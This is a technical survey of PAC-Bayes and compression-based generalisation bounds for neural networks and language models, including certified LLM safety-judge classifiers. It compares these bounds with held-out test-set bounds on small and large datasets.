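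Improving the result requires better lower limits on a and b. If the analyst fixes h before seeing the sample, PAC-Bayes bounds can supply them, but only the examples that h gets wrong provide information about b. With a 5% error rate, that is 50 out of 1,000 examples. If h depends on the sample, the limits must hold for every possible h. Leblanc and Germain derived such limits for majority votes. Their bounds for single classifiers were as little as half the size of those from standard methods, but the classifiers were sometimes less accurate.

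For a neural network, the natural fixed model is the one at the posterior's mean. If the loss were a convex function of the weights, Jensen's inequality would make the mean network's risk at most the average risk, and the PAC-Bayes bound would apply to it directly. Neural network losses are not convex. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, therefore calculate the exact price of the switch. Let G, the Jensen gap, be the mean network's loss minus the average loss of the noisy networks. Then

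loss of the mean network on new data ≤ its loss on the sample + PAC-Bayes penalty + (G on new data − G on the sample).

For a posterior with Gaussian noise of width σ on every weight and a mean within distance R of zero, they bound the term in brackets by

2cRσ√(β²J + ℓ²H)/√n + 8σ²B√(2 ln(8/δ)/n).

J and H grow with the first and second derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, so they are small when the weights are in a flat region. The constants ℓ and β bound the slope and curvature of the loss, B bounds the size of G relative to σ², and c can be set to √π. Both parts shrink as the noise decreases, but the KL divergence then grows like 1/σ².

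The resulting bounds are not useful as certificates. Lemire Paquin and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, and at the true sample size every optimised bound was 100%. To compare their bound with an older one, they had to calculate both as if there were 6 billion or 100 billion examples. They also replaced worst-case values of J and H with the largest values seen during training, so the figures would not be guarantees even for samples that large. Both bounds rose as the networks got wider, although the test error fell slightly. The theory did lead to a useful training penalty based on J and H, which raised test accuracy from 78.8% to as much as 81.7% in large-batch training on CIFAR-10.

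A method called disintegration gives a weaker guarantee for a single fixed network. The analyst draws one network from the posterior and must deploy that one. The bound holds for it with high probability over both the sample and the draw.

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, leave the deployed network unchanged and certify a simpler surrogate. They then add an upper limit on the rate at which the two models disagree to the surrogate's certificate, as Bax and Le do with retrained classifiers. Suppose the surrogate's certificate is 9.3% and the two models disagree on 20 of 1,000 fresh unlabelled examples. At δ = 0.025, the binomial upper limit on the disagreement rate is 3.1%, so the network's certificate is 12.4%, with a total failure probability of at most 5%.

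Bazinet and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds this way for standard image and text classifiers, including a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a GPT-2 on Amazon reviews. They classify a 2025 bound by Than and Phan, which also covers unmodified networks, as vacuous. An inaccurate surrogate raises the bound both through its own risk and through its disagreement with the network. If the network's risk is 5% and the surrogate's is 8%, the two must disagree on at least 3% of inputs, so the bound cannot be below 11%.

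### Models written in a finite code

Suppose the analyst fixes a code in advance, meaning a rule that turns strings of bits into models. If no codeword is the beginning of another, we can give each model a prior probability of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, and by Kraft's inequality these probabilities add up to at most 1. For a posterior that puts everything on one model, the KL divergence is the logarithm of one over the model's prior probability. So

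KL(Q||P) ≤ description length × ln 2.

A compressed file doesn't usually mark its own end, so the code also has to record the file's length. In the scheme Lamb and colleagues use, recording the length adds 11 bits to an 80-bit file, for a total of 91 bits, or 63 nats.

Suppose this model misclassifies 20% of the sample. With n = 792 and δ = 0.025, K in the kl form is (63.1 + 7.7)/792, or 0.089, and the certificate is 39.7%. With 300,000 examples, K falls to 0.00025 and the certificate is 20.9%.

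A practical model can be encoded in 80 bits if most of it is fixed beforehand. Lamb and colleagues describe a safety judge whose code contains only 32 two-bit adjustments to a pretrained language model and one 16-bit scale. The decoder, which turns the code back into a model, may include the architecture, random seeds and even pretrained weights, provided none of them depend on the certification data. The analyst can also compress a network in many ways and keep the version with the lowest bound, but the code must include any setting the decoder needs. Recording which of 100 settings was used takes 7 bits.

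Unlike a certificate for a stochastic posterior, a compression certificate applies to a model that always gives the same answer for the same input, so its errors on the sample can be counted exactly without drawing thousands of networks. But the certified model is the compressed one, which may be less accurate than the original. The code must also specify every stored weight, including details that hardly affect the predictions, whereas a stochastic posterior incurs a smaller penalty for weights that tolerate noise.

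For a single model, a union bound with unequal shares of δ is again slightly tighter. With the Chernoff bound, it gives 39.1% instead of 39.7% in the case with 792 examples. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that their basic bound is a weighted union bound of this kind, which they put in PAC-Bayes form so that they could add noise to the model's weights.

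### Compressing image classifiers

Zhou and colleagues first applied the basic bound to SqueezeNet, a small image classifier that fits in 0.47 MiB. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, so encoding the classifier takes more than 2 nats per image. The certified error rate was 98.6%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing among the 1,000 classes.

They then compressed another small network, MobileNet, to 452 KiB by removing two thirds of its weights and rounding the rest to a small set of values. Adding Gaussian noise to the remaining weights reduced the effective size to 350 KiB and gave certificates of 96.5% for the error rate and 89% for the chance that the correct label is not among the five most probable. On MNIST, a network compressed to an effective 6.2 KiB had a certificate of 46%. These better figures apply to networks with noisy weights, which are still stochastic classifiers.

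The same study tested whether networks that overfit are harder to compress. Zhou and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing varying shares of the labels with random ones. The networks could fit all the labels in every case, and the researchers could remove half of the weights with almost no loss of training accuracy. When they removed more, training accuracy fell faster for the networks trained on more random labels.

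Removing weights from a finished network is a wasteful way to shorten its code. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, instead restricted training to a small random part of weight space. They set the network's D weights to

θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where θ₀ is the random initialisation, P is a fixed random matrix and w contains only d trainable numbers, with d much smaller than D. The decoder can regenerate θ₀ and P from a seed, so the code contains only w. Training also rounds the entries of w to L shared levels, which it learns at the same time. The code length is then at most about

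d·H + L(16 + log₂ d) + 2 bits,

where H is the entropy of the levels, the average number of bits needed to record which level an entry uses.

For example, 1,000 entries with seven levels and an entropy of 2.5 bits per entry need about 2,700 bits. Including the overhead for recording the length, the total is about 1,880 nats, regardless of how many weights the full network has. If the network misclassifies 2% of 60,000 training images, the kl form gives a certificate of 7.7% at δ = 0.025.

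The table gives the certificates that Lotfi and colleagues compared, all with priors that use none of the training data.

| Dataset | Zhou and colleagues (noisy) | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (noisy) | Lotfi and colleagues (fixed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46% | 21.7% | 11.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.6% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 90.0% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 94.6% |
| ImageNet | 96.5% | not available | 93.5% |

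The fixed models have the smallest certificates on every dataset, so the shorter code reduced the bounds more than removing the noise increased them. The bounds are still far from the test errors of good networks, especially on the harder datasets. Learning the prior on part of the data reduced them to 1.4% on MNIST, 16.6% on CIFAR-10 and 40.9% on ImageNet. But Lotfi and colleagues objected to learned priors because a plain held-out bound on the prior alone was competitive with earlier certificates of this kind, and sometimes better. Picard-Weibel and colleagues later developed the same objection.

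They considered the data-free bounds more informative because these change with the structure of the problem. Shuffling the images' pixels made the bound worse, and starting from a network pretrained on other images improved it. On rotated digits, a network designed to treat rotated images alike had a lower bound.

### Language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) extended the compression approach to such models with a method called SubLoRA. It builds on LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. SubLoRA generates those thin matrices from a small random subspace. It gave a non-vacuous bound on how often the model's top prediction is wrong, whereas LoRA alone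 gave a vacuous one.

That work treated each document as one example. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) instead treated each token as an example, which makes n much larger for the same text and allows longer codes. Tokens in a document are not independent, so the proof compares each token's loss with its expected value given the preceding text.

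Marc Finzi and colleagues derived a sharper token-level bound in 2025. Leaving out a few technical details, it limits the expected loss per token to

training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C,

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, Σ reflects the variance of the loss, and C is the description length in nats divided by the number of training tokens. They rounded the trained weights to 4 bits each. A common rule for using computing power efficiently is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, which makes C about 0.14. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound then exceeds the training loss by at least 2 nats per token. The ratio of bits to tokens stays the same as models grow, so this code can't make the gap shrink with scale.

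Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, removed the dependence on the number of parameters by encoding the training process instead of the final weights:

1. The encoder and decoder start with the same untrained "student" model, random seed and training rule.
2. The student generates a numbered list of possible training batches.
3. A "teacher" model, trained on real text, selects one batch in such a way that the selected batches follow the teacher's distribution.
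4. The code records the number of the selected batch. This takes about as many bits as the KL divergence of the teacher from the student.
5. The student trains on that batch, and steps 2 to 5 repeat.

The decoder can replay the process from the recorded numbers without the teacher. If the teacher and student agree, a step adds almost nothing to the code length, however large the models are. Computing the code length only requires adding up the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. Writing the code itself could take far longer, because the search for a suitable batch grows exponentially with the divergence.

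For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the code needed roughly 1 bit per parameter, and fewer for larger models. At 1 bit, the formula's gap is at least 0.64 nats instead of 2. The bounds for models with up to billions of parameters were lower than those from 4-bit rounding, even when Qiu and colleagues assumed that rounding did not reduce accuracy. However, the certificate applies to the student, not the teacher trained on real text. The method also needs access to training, so it can't certify a finished model from its weights alone.

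An older shortcut estimates a model's description length by predicting each block of labels with a model trained on the earlier blocks, adding up the bits needed to encode the labels, and subtracting the bits that the final model would need for them. Qiu and colleagues point out that this difference, called the prequential regret, is not the length of any code from which the model could be recovered. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) partly justify the estimate. When the final model fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper limit on the model's description length under the distribution of models that the training algorithm produces. Nobody can write down the corresponding code, because that distribution depends on the unknown data distribution. The limit holds only on average over samples. Yang and colleagues note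 that researchers still debate whether such arguments from simplicity explain generalisation in networks with more weights than examples.

### How much of the divergence comes from the choice of weights

Many settings of a network's weights compute exactly the same function, yet the KL divergence treats them as different. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, study this for ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Their simplest example has one hidden unit:

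f(x) = w₂ · max(w₁x, 0).

Multiplying w₁ by ten and dividing w₂ by ten leaves f unchanged. If the prior for each weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the posterior for each is a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the total KL divergence is 1 nat. Rescaling the posterior's means and standard deviations by the same factors raises the divergence to 99 nats, although the posterior still represents the same distribution over functions. Larger factors can make the divergence arbitrarily large.

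Ideally, the bound would use the divergence between distributions over functions, which is never larger than the one between distributions over weights, but nobody knows how to compute it for a real network. Rouchouse and colleagues instead look for the rescaling of the hidden units that minimises the divergence between weight distributions. For a Gaussian prior centred at zero, they prove that exactly one rescaling is best and that adjusting one unit at a time converges to it. The bound stays valid because the posterior may depend on the data, and the empirical error doesn't change because rescaling leaves the functions the same.

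They tested the method on fully connected MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and on a CIFAR-10 network with 5.2 million. The divergence typically fell to about a quarter of its original value and the bound to about half, which made some vacuous bounds non-vacuous. In these experiments, roughly three quarters of the divergence came from how the weights represented the function. The true share may be higher, since the method doesn't remove other redundancies, such as the freedom to reorder hidden units.

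The improvement from rescaling may be smaller with better priors. The experiments used priors centred at zero, and Dziugaite and Roy had already found that centring the prior on the random initialisation gives much better bounds. The proof that a single best rescaling exists does not cover such priors. The certificates still apply only to stochastic networks, so rescaling reduces the penalty for a noisy posterior but does not remove the need for noise.

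## Small samples: PAC-Bayes against holding data out

Holding out 5,000 of 60,000 examples hardly affects training, and the test-set bound is then within about a percentage point of the observed error. With only 30 examples, holding out 15 leaves half the data for training. PAC-Bayes allows the posterior to depend on every example, so it should help most when data are scarce. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025), a paper on learning from very few examples, sets out both kinds of bound.

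### What each method costs

A small sample also makes the PAC-Bayes bound looser. Foong and colleagues point out that the bound's lower-order terms are not negligible when n is small. The main one is the ln(2√n) term in the kl form. Suppose a stochastic classifier makes no errors on the sample and its posterior equals its prior. With n = 30 and δ = 0.1, the Chernoff bound on its risk is 7.4%, while the kl form gives 14.5%. With n = 60,000, the two differ by only 0.01 percentage points.

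Moving the posterior away from the prior also raises the certificate more when the sample is small. The first nat of KL divergence adds 2.8 percentage points in the example with 30 points, whereas a nat added about 0.2 in the running example with 1,000 points.

Langford made an early comparison of PAC-Bayes and test-set bounds, using support vector machines on eight problems with between 145 and 1,428 examples. He split each dataset 70/30 into training and test examples. Foong and colleagues note that the test-set bound was tighter than PAC-Bayes on the smallest problems, which had about 145 examples.

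His choice of posterior helps explain this result. The prior is a standard Gaussian over the weights of a linear classifier, and the posterior is the same Gaussian moved a distance μ in the direction of the trained weights, so the KL divergence between them is μ²/2. The posterior's error on an example depends on μ times the normalised margin, which measures how far the example lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. A larger μ makes the randomised classifier behave more like the trained one, but the KL penalty grows with μ².

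Suppose the trained classifier gets all 145 examples right, each with a normalised margin of 0.2. Raising μ from 5 to 10 cuts the randomised classifier's error rate on these examples from 16% to 2%, but raises the divergence from 12.5 to 50 nats. At δ = 0.05, the best choice of μ gives an upper bound on the risk of about 36%. If a classifier makes no errors on 44 held-out examples, the held-out bound at the same δ is 6.6%.

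Langford also had a result that favoured bounds computed on training data. For decision trees on 13 datasets, he compared a test-set bound that held out 20% of the data with a union bound that used all of it for training. The union bound gave larger shares of δ to trees that the learning algorithm could reach in fewer choices, and it was sometimes tighter on the smaller datasets. Training on all the data can therefore give a better guarantee, at least for classifiers with a short description.

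### Learners trained for their own bound

A comparison on ordinary datasets depends on the learning algorithm, which may suit one kind of bound better than another. Foong and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate learner for each bound. They wanted to know how tight the bounds could be in principle, so they used methods that require too much computation for large problems.

In their artificial tasks, each input was a single number between −2 and 2, and its label was the sign of a smooth random function at that point. The datasets had 30 or 60 points, and δ was 0.1. They kept only tasks in which the two labels were about equally common, so that guessing had a risk of about one half. For each task they generated another 300 points to estimate the classifier's actual risk.

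Each learner was a neural network that took a dataset as input and produced a Gaussian distribution over the weights of a classifier. The researchers adjusted its settings on 80,000 tasks to minimise the average bound, then evaluated it on 1,024 new ones. The PAC-Bayes learners also produced a prior from part of each dataset, and some versions learned the comparison function Δ or Catoni's parameter β. All these settings were fixed before the new tasks, so the bounds on those tasks remained valid. Finally, they improved each posterior by gradient descent on its own dataset.

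For the test-set bounds, the learner only had to minimise the held-out error, since every test-set bound rises with it. It produced almost deterministic classifiers, which the researchers made fully deterministic so that they could apply the binomial tail directly.

They varied the share of data used for the prior, or for training in the case of the test-set learner, from zero to 80%. The results were:

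- The kl form of the PAC-Bayes bound was the loosest of the PAC-Bayes bounds. It has no parameter to adapt to the tasks.
- Catoni's bound and the bound with a learned Δ were nearly identical, and both were close to the log-free limit. Further work on the comparison function would have gained almost nothing here.
- With 40% of the data used for the prior, these two bounds were slightly tighter than the Chernoff test-set bound at any split.
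- The binomial tail bound, with 40% of the data for training and 60% for testing, was the tightest of all.

None of the bounds includes a correction for choosing the best split afterwards. The comparison is therefore fair, but the best values are slightly too low to serve as certificates.

Suppose 18 of 30 examples (60%) are held out for testing. If the classifier makes no errors on them, the binomial tail and the Chernoff form both give a bound of 12%. With one error, the binomial tail gives 20% and the Chernoff form 24%. PAC-Bayes bounds of this type can at best match the Chernoff form, so they start at a disadvantage to the binomial tail whenever there are any errors.

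At the 40% split, the test-set learner had the tightest guarantee but roughly double the true risk of the PAC-Bayes learner. It had trained on only 12 of the 30 points, whereas the PAC-Bayes learner used those 12 to make a first guess and the other 18 to refine it.

A hypothetical example shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose the test-set classifier makes one error on the 18 points, an error rate of 5.6%, so its binomial bound is 20%. Suppose the PAC-Bayes posterior has half that error rate and a KL divergence of 1 nat. Even the log-free inequality then gives a bound of 24%. This bound is looser despite the lower error rate because the KL penalty outweighs the reduction in errors.

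The test-set learner is therefore the better choice for stating the lowest possible limit on the risk, and the PAC-Bayes learner for making the fewest mistakes. The size of the gap may differ on real problems, because the inputs here were one-dimensional, the distributions were Gaussian, and analysts rarely have 80,000 related tasks on which to tune a learner. Without those tasks, a PAC-Bayes analyst has to guess β or use the kl form, which did worst. The test-set learner would also do worse, since it would have to learn from 12 points with no experience of similar tasks.

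### A test set of eight examples

Later the same year, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*. They call a method self-certified if it uses all the available data both to train a predictor and to give it a tight certificate. They argue that PAC-Bayes already achieves this on small datasets.

They started from four real datasets: Bioresponse (3,751 examples), Spambase (4,601), Har (10,299) and Mammography (11,183). To imitate scarcity, they discarded up to 98% of the examples at random. They then compared two procedures, both with small fully connected networks:

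- An ordinary network trained on 90% of the remaining data, with a test-set bound from the other 10%.
- A stochastic network trained on all the remaining data, with a prior learned on between 50% and 80% of it and a PAC-Bayes certificate from the rest.

The PAC-Bayes certificates and the test-set bounds each had a total failure probability of 0.035. The PAC-Bayes certificates were clearly tighter when at least 75% of the data was discarded. On the smallest versions of Spambase (92 examples) and Bioresponse (75 examples), the test-set bounds reached 70–80%, while the PAC-Bayes certificates stayed below 20% for Spambase and below 50% for Bioresponse.

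The size of the test set accounts for much of this difference. Ten per cent of 75 is about eight examples, and eight examples can't give a useful guarantee however good the classifier is:

| Errors on 8 test examples | Binomial tail | Chernoff form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 34% |
| 1 | 50% | 56% |
| 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 3 | 73% | 80% |

If the classifier makes no errors on the held-out examples, the upper bound on its error rate is still 34%. One error raises the bound to about 50%, the error rate of a coin flip, and about three errors correspond to bounds of 70–80%.

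The PAC-Bayes certificate used more examples, with a certification set of 20% to 50% of the data, or 15 to 37 of the 75 examples. With 37 examples, no errors and a posterior equal to the prior, the kl form gives a bound of 15.4% at the δ of 0.025 that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used for this step. If the same 37 examples were a test set, the binomial tail would give 8.7%. The experiment therefore compares PAC-Bayes with a particularly small test set rather than with the best use of held-out data.

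Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues acknowledge that the share of data held out could affect their conclusions, but say that holding out 20% gave similar results. This is plausible, since 20% of 75 is only 15 examples. Six errors on 15 examples give a binomial bound of 66%, not much better than the 73% for three errors on eight. The split that worked best for Foong and colleagues would hold out 45 of the 75. If the error rate stayed at about 38%, the bound would be 52%, close to the PAC-Bayes result for Bioresponse. However, the error rate might rise, because only 30 examples would be left for training.

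PAC-Bayes had no such advantage on the other two datasets, Har and Mammography. After 98% of the data was removed, they still had 206 and 224 examples, so their test sets had more than 20 examples. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues attribute the lack of advantage to this larger number of examples.

They suggest other causes for the disagreement with Foong and colleagues. They used real data with many dimensions, whereas Foong and colleagues used synthetic, one-dimensional tasks. They also trained each posterior directly on a PAC-Bayes bound, whereas the earlier learners had been trained on thousands of tasks. Both differences could matter, but neither is needed to explain why eight test examples gave bounds of 70–80%.

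The small PAC-Bayes certificates also need checking. With 92 Spambase examples, the certification set has at most 46. Even if the posterior equals the prior, one error on 46 examples gives a certificate of 19%, and two give 23%. An average certificate below 20% therefore requires almost perfect classification. In an earlier paper by the same group, networks with access to 3,700 Spambase examples had a test error of about 6%, or roughly three errors in 46, which would give a certificate of 27%. The group's earlier test error of 26% on the full Bioresponse data would give a certificate of about 54% on 37 examples, above the reported 50%.

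One possible reason is that the posterior fitted the certification examples better than it would fit new ones, although a larger KL divergence should offset at least part of that gain. Another is that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried several shares of data for the prior and kept the one with the best certificate. They mention no correction for this choice. If there were four candidates, dividing δ by four would raise the 19% above to 22%. This would not close the gap to the test-set bounds, but without such a correction the reported values are too low to be strict certificates.

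The experiment also doesn't show that training on all the data produced better predictors. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues note that a predictor trained on all the data has no test error to check, but in this experiment they had discarded thousands of labelled examples and could have used them to measure the risk. When they did hold out a test set for both kinds of network, the test errors were similar.

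### Safety judges certified on 792 to 300,567 examples

Lamb and colleagues tested PAC-Bayes in 2026 on a practical small-data problem. Adapting a language model that judges the safety of other models' outputs to a new set of rules requires labelled examples, which can be scarce. The researchers started from five existing judges, two from the Llama Guard 3 family and three from the Qwen3Guard family, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on four datasets:

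| Dataset | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 196 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 336 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 1,925 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 33,396 |

The researchers based their compression certificates for fixed models on the description length of the fine-tuning update. They trained and certified on all the training examples, with δ = 0.05, and used the test set only to check the result.

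They compared several kinds of update. Besides standard LoRA, they tried LoRA-XS, which trains only a small square matrix for each weight matrix. LoRA-GT, their own variant, trains between one and four numbers per layer, rounds them to a few bits and uses one scale for the whole model. These are the results for the Qwen3Guard judge with 8 billion parameters, with the certificate followed by the test error:

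| Dataset | LoRA | LoRA-XS | LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 100% / 9.7% | 99.6% / 14.3% | 36.0% / 15.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 100% / 10.7% | 96.5% / 13.7% | 26.5% / 14.3% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 100% / 11.2% | 39.3% / 14.9% | 17.8% / 15.1% |
| BeaverTails | 100% / 14.1% | 22.5% / 16.8% | 16.9% / 16.2% |

The most compressed updates had the best certificates. LoRA-GT had the best certificate in all 40 combinations of judge, dataset and loss (the error rate or the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probability). On BeaverTails, its certificates were within two percentage points of the test error for every judge. The size of the judge affected the certificates less than the length of the update did.

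Standard LoRA always had the lowest test error but never had a useful certificate. Its reported errors are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the version with the lowest test error. They describe the loss of accuracy from compression as modest in many settings. On BeaverTails it was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points, and most of it was already there before rounding, so it came mainly from training so few numbers. The loss was sometimes much larger elsewhere. On Aegis, the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard judge had a test error of 11.8% with LoRA and 28.2% with LoRA-GT.

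### How many examples a validation bound needs

Lamb and colleagues also compared their certificates with bounds from held-out examples. They set aside between 0.1% and 50% of the training data and computed the Chernoff form on it. With very small held-out shares, PAC-Bayes was tighter on every dataset, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. The validation bound became tighter at about these points:

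| Dataset | Share held out | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Egida | 10% | 79 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 10% | 134 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 1% | 290 |

On BeaverTails, the PAC-Bayes and validation bounds stayed within three percentage points of each other. The researchers conclude that PAC-Bayes is most useful on the smaller datasets, where a competitive validation bound requires holding out a large share of the data.

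Holding out 10% of the examples is a substantial loss only if the judge becomes much worse by training without them. Its update consists of a few dozen small numbers, so it probably doesn't get much worse when the training set shrinks from 792 to 713 examples. The binomial tail would also give a tighter bound than PAC-Bayes somewhat earlier than the Chernoff form did. With 13 errors on 79 examples, the Chernoff bound is 28% and the binomial bound is 25%, compared with LoRA-GT certificates of 36–40% on Egida.

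Held-out data can also certify an update of any length, an advantage that this comparison of bounds can hide. Suppose a standard LoRA judge trained on 90% of Egida makes 8 errors on the other 79 examples, about the rate that LoRA judges had on the test set. Its binomial bound would be about 18%, half the best PAC-Bayes certificate on this dataset, and the judge would also be more accurate than the compressed ones. So even with only 792 examples, holding out a test set looks like the better choice.

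Like Dziugaite and colleagues, Lamb and colleagues object that a bound from held-out data does not explain why a model generalises. Two updates with the same held-out error get the same bound, even if one takes a thousand bits to encode and the other a million. But someone who only needs a limit on the error rate has no reason to penalise the longer update if it makes no more mistakes than the shorter one.

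### Choosing a judge by its certificate

In a last experiment, Lamb and colleagues used the certificate to choose between models. They trained nine versions of a LoRA-GT update for the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard judge, varying how many numbers each version stored per layer and how many bits each number took. Under one rule, they picked the version with the lowest certificate. Under the other, they held out 10% of the training data and picked the version with the fewest errors on it. They then computed PAC-Bayes certificates for both choices on the full training set.

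| Dataset | Chosen by certificate: test error | Certificate | Chosen by validation: test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 20.4% | 39.4% | 16.8% | 56.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 16.4% | 29.7% | 17.0% | 36.6% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28.7% | 31.6% | 28.4% | 32.6% |
| BeaverTails | 21.3% | 22.6% | 21.5% | 22.7% |

The average test errors were similar, at 21.7% for the certificate rule and 20.9% for the validation rule. Nearly all the difference comes from Egida, where the certificate rule picked the shortest version, with one two-bit number per layer, and the validation rule picked the longest, with four four-bit numbers.

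The relative weight of errors and bits in the bound explains this choice. By the formula for the kl form's relative weights, one percentage point of training error on Egida matters about as much as 11 bits of description length, if we use the test error as a stand-in for the training error. A more accurate update therefore gives a better bound only if its description is very short. On BeaverTails, which has almost 400 times as many examples, a percentage point matters as much as about 330 bits, so the choice depends mainly on errors and the two rules nearly agree. Likewise, for LoRA-GT, rounding to two bits gave the best average certificates on the two small datasets, while four bits were better on the two large ones.

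The Egida result is only weak evidence that the certificate picks worse judges. The test set has 196 examples, and the two error rates correspond to 40 and 33 errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment also covers just one judge.

The 56.8% certificate makes the validation choice look worse than necessary, because the 79 held-out examples can themselves provide a bound if δ is divided among the nine versions. If the chosen judge made 13 errors on them, close to its test error rate, the binomial upper bound would be about 30%. That is lower than either PAC-Bayes certificate in the Egida row, and the chosen judge might be the better of the two.

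### When the tighter guarantee belongs to the worse classifier

The three studies' results on tightness are more consistent than their conclusions. PAC-Bayes gives a clearly tighter bound than a test set of about eight examples, which is too small to certify even a perfect classifier. Against 18 test points, it can match the Chernoff bound but is looser than the binomial tail bound, even with learners tuned for PAC-Bayes. With several hundred examples or more, a validation set of 79 to 290 examples was enough to give a tighter bound than PAC-Bayes on three of the four safety datasets. In these results, PAC-Bayes gives the tighter guarantee only when the sample is so small that the analyst can't spare even a few dozen examples. For samples this small, the best evidence on real data comes from an experiment that used a very small test set and didn't correct for the choice of split.

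Picard-Weibel and colleagues likewise found that a test-set bound on the prior was usually tighter than the published PAC-Bayes certificate. Their cases involved larger datasets, so the small-sample studies show that having little data does not by itself reverse the result.

Only two of the studies measured risk well enough to judge whether the bounds track it. In both, the classifier with the smaller bound could be the less accurate one. Foong and colleagues compared different kinds of bound. Their test-set learner had less data to train on, but a smaller gap between its bound and its risk. Lamb and colleagues used the same PAC-Bayes bound to rank updates of different lengths, and the bound was smaller for the short updates even where the longer ones made fewer mistakes.

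When several classifiers share a test set, the one with the fewest test errors always has the lowest test-set bound, because the allowance for chance depends only on the number of errors. This ranking can still be wrong by chance, especially with only a few dozen examples. With PAC-Bayes, the penalty also differs between classifiers, and in a small sample these differences can amount to tens of percentage points.

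More data reduce the problem but don't always remove it. On BeaverTails, the certificates of the five LoRA-GT judges followed the order of their test errors, apart from one tie. On Aegis, with almost 29,000 training examples, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard judge had a test error of 13.9% and a certificate of 22.7%. The 0.6-billion-parameter one had a higher test error, 17.7%, but a lower certificate, 18.6%. The gap in test error is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The larger judge's update stored twice as many numbers per layer.

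## Do certificates rank classifiers as held-out error does?

If the less accurate of two safety judges has the lower certificate, then certificates can rank classifiers wrongly. To find out how often they do, we have to compare certificates with test errors over many classifiers and summarise how well the two agree.

### Two measures of agreement

The Pearson correlation measures how close the points come to a straight line when each classifier's certificate is plotted against its test error. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear relation. The Kendall correlation uses only the order of the classifiers on each measure. It is the number of pairs of classifiers that the certificate and the test error put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

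The two can disagree badly, as with these four invented classifiers:

| Classifier | Test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 8% |
| B | 3% | 7% |
| C | 4% | 6% |
| D | 20% | 30% |

The Pearson correlation is 0.99, because D lies so far from A, B and C that a straight line fits all four points well. The Kendall correlation is 0, because the three pairs that include D are in the right order and the three pairs among A, B and C are reversed.

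Adding a few very bad classifiers to a study therefore raises the Pearson correlation, even though they could be rejected without a certificate. Someone choosing a model cares about the order among the good ones, and above all about how much higher the chosen model's test error is than the best model's. Here C has the lowest certificate, but its test error is two points higher than A's.

### What the complexity term contributes

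The complexity term of a certificate is the amount by which it exceeds the empirical error. In the running example, this is 4.3 points.

If the complexity term is the same for every classifier, it can't change their order. With 1,000 examples and a KL divergence of 5 for every classifier, empirical errors of 2%, 5% and 10% give certificates of 5.1%, 9.3% and 15.5%. The Kendall correlation between certificate and test error then equals the one between empirical error and test error. That correlation may be high, but the complexity term does not contribute to it.

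Certificates with learned priors often come close to this case. The convolutional MNIST network with a certificate of 1.55% had an empirical error of 1.27%. Its posterior was only about 0.0001 nats per example from the prior, so the 1.27% is almost a held-out error. If certificates ranked such networks well, that would mostly show that held-out error ranks them well.

The complexity term helps rank classifiers only if it corrects for overfitting that has made the empirical error too low. So the first baseline for a certificate is the empirical error alone.

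### Fourteen certificates from seven datasets

The 14 published certificates that Picard-Weibel and colleagues collected seem to be strong evidence that certificates track test error. Their Pearson correlation with the test error of the network at the centre of the prior is 0.99, and their Kendall correlation is 0.96, with 89 of the 91 pairs in the right order. The plain test-set bound orders 90 pairs correctly, for a Kendall correlation of 0.98.

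That one-pair advantage means little. Picard-Weibel and colleagues calculated the test-set bounds from the same test errors, so the order could change only where the certification sets differed in size. The certificates also apply to the posteriors, not to the networks at the centre of the priors, and they too rank 90 pairs correctly when compared with the posteriors' own test errors.

Both correlations are high mainly because some datasets are harder than others. Test errors run from 1% on MNIST to 26% on Bioresponse, and 73 of the 91 pairs compare networks trained on different datasets. Replacing each certificate with the average for its dataset removes all information about the individual network, but the averages still put 70 of those 73 pairs in the right order, compared with 71 for the actual certificates. Ranking classifiers across datasets also has little practical use, because nobody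 has to choose between a classifier for handwritten digits and one for photographs.

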